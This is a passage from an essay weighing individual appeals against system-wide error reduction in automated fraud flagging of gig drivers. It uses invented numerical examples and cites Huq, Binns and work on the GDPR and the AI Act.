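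Paying for errors works less well for safety alerts. A company can compensate a driver for three lost evenings, but not the victims of a shooting. The risk of having to pay would also strengthen its incentive to report harmless people.

### One person's right against the lowest total error

Supporters of prior review and review on request think a company owes each person something. Huq and other supporters of system-wide solutions care more about how many people the system gets wrong. The two aims conflict when they need the same staff.

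A hypothetical platform has 10,000 fraud flags, of which 400 are wrong, and 1,000 hours of skilled staff time. Staff could spend six minutes reviewing each flag. In this example, reviewers working at this speed clear 40% of the honest drivers and 1% of the fraudsters. Alternatively, staff could use the time to study past errors and improve the software until it produces only 150 wrong flags without missing more fraud.

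The platform could also split the time, spending 700 hours on improvements and 300 on complaints. Suppose the improvements reduce the wrong flags to 200, and half of the honest drivers and 5% of the fraudsters complain. That makes 580 complaints, with about 31 minutes for each. With that much time, reviewers might clear 80% of the honest complainants and only 1% of the dishonest ones.

| | Review every flag | Only improve the software | Improve it and hear complaints |
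|---|---|---|---|
| Honest drivers still locked out | 240 | 150 | 120 |
| Fraudsters let back in | 96 | 0 | about 5 |
| Total errors | 336 | 150 | about 125 |
| Honest drivers whose case a person reviewed | 400 | 0 | 100 |

These figures are invented, but they show that a right to object can reduce errors as well as respect the individual. The result depends on how many wrongly locked-out drivers object. If only a quarter do, reviewers clear 40 drivers and leave 160 locked out, ten more than if the platform had spent all its time on the software.

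At that point, giving fifty honest drivers a hearing means that ten more honest drivers lose their accounts. Someone who only counts errors would abolish the hearings, while someone who thinks each driver is owed a hearing would keep them, although the ten drivers might reasonably disagree. The hearings seem worth keeping when people's livelihoods are at stake, partly because without them a company could make any mistake permanent. The case for counting errors is much stronger for deleted comments.

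Appeals can even increase errors by themselves. In an essay in Psyche, Huq imagines that mostly wealthy parents appeal against low grades that their children deserved, and that flawed human reviewers raise them. The condition is simple. Let *H* be the number of justified complaints and *G* the number of unjustified ones. If reviewers accept a share *c* of the justified complaints and a share *w* of the others, appeals reduce errors only if

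*c* × *H* > *w* × *G*.

In the example above, reviewers correct 80 errors and create about five. If 1,000 fraudsters also complained and reviewers believed 10% of them, reviewers would create 100 errors and correct 80. Binns and Huq both worry that the people who object aren't the ones who most need help. But a platform can measure *c* and *w* and train its reviewers, so Huq's example is a better argument against careless appeals than against appeals in general.

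System oversight and individual justice also conflict in a way that unlimited staff would not resolve. Suppose two drivers make the same detour for a sick passenger, and one reviewer excuses it while another doesn't. Under system oversight, this inconsistency is a fault, which the platform could fix with a rule that medical detours are acceptable. Both drivers would benefit. But the next driver will have a reason that the new rule doesn't cover, and individual justice requires reviewers to be willing to consider it. The more freedom reviewers have to make such exceptions, the more often similar drivers will get different results.

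### Using one complaint to correct many decisions

The conceptions fit together better if the company learns from each complaint. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* notes that a challenge to one decision can uncover systemic errors. Suppose a driver proves that a road was closed on 3 May. The platform can then search for everyone the software flagged on that road that day, and reopen 40 accounts after one complaint. This answers part of Binns's objection, because the other 39 drivers didn't need the time or confidence to appeal. It also gives the engineers a specific fault to fix.

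System oversight can in turn improve individual review. The article *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* calls for continuous and rigorous testing of whether human control works, and warns that untested oversight could make things worse for the people affected. A company that does this testing monitors its reviewers along with the rest of the system, and can lower the quota or change the screen if they miss too many wrong flags.

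People can also object as a group. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes several versions of a group right to contest AI systems. A drivers' union could use such a right to challenge a rule that treats long waits at an airport as suspicious, instead of helping 300 drivers appeal one at a time. The platform would then have to defend the rule with figures on how often it was wrong. But a driver whom the software flagged for another reason would still need a person to review that account.
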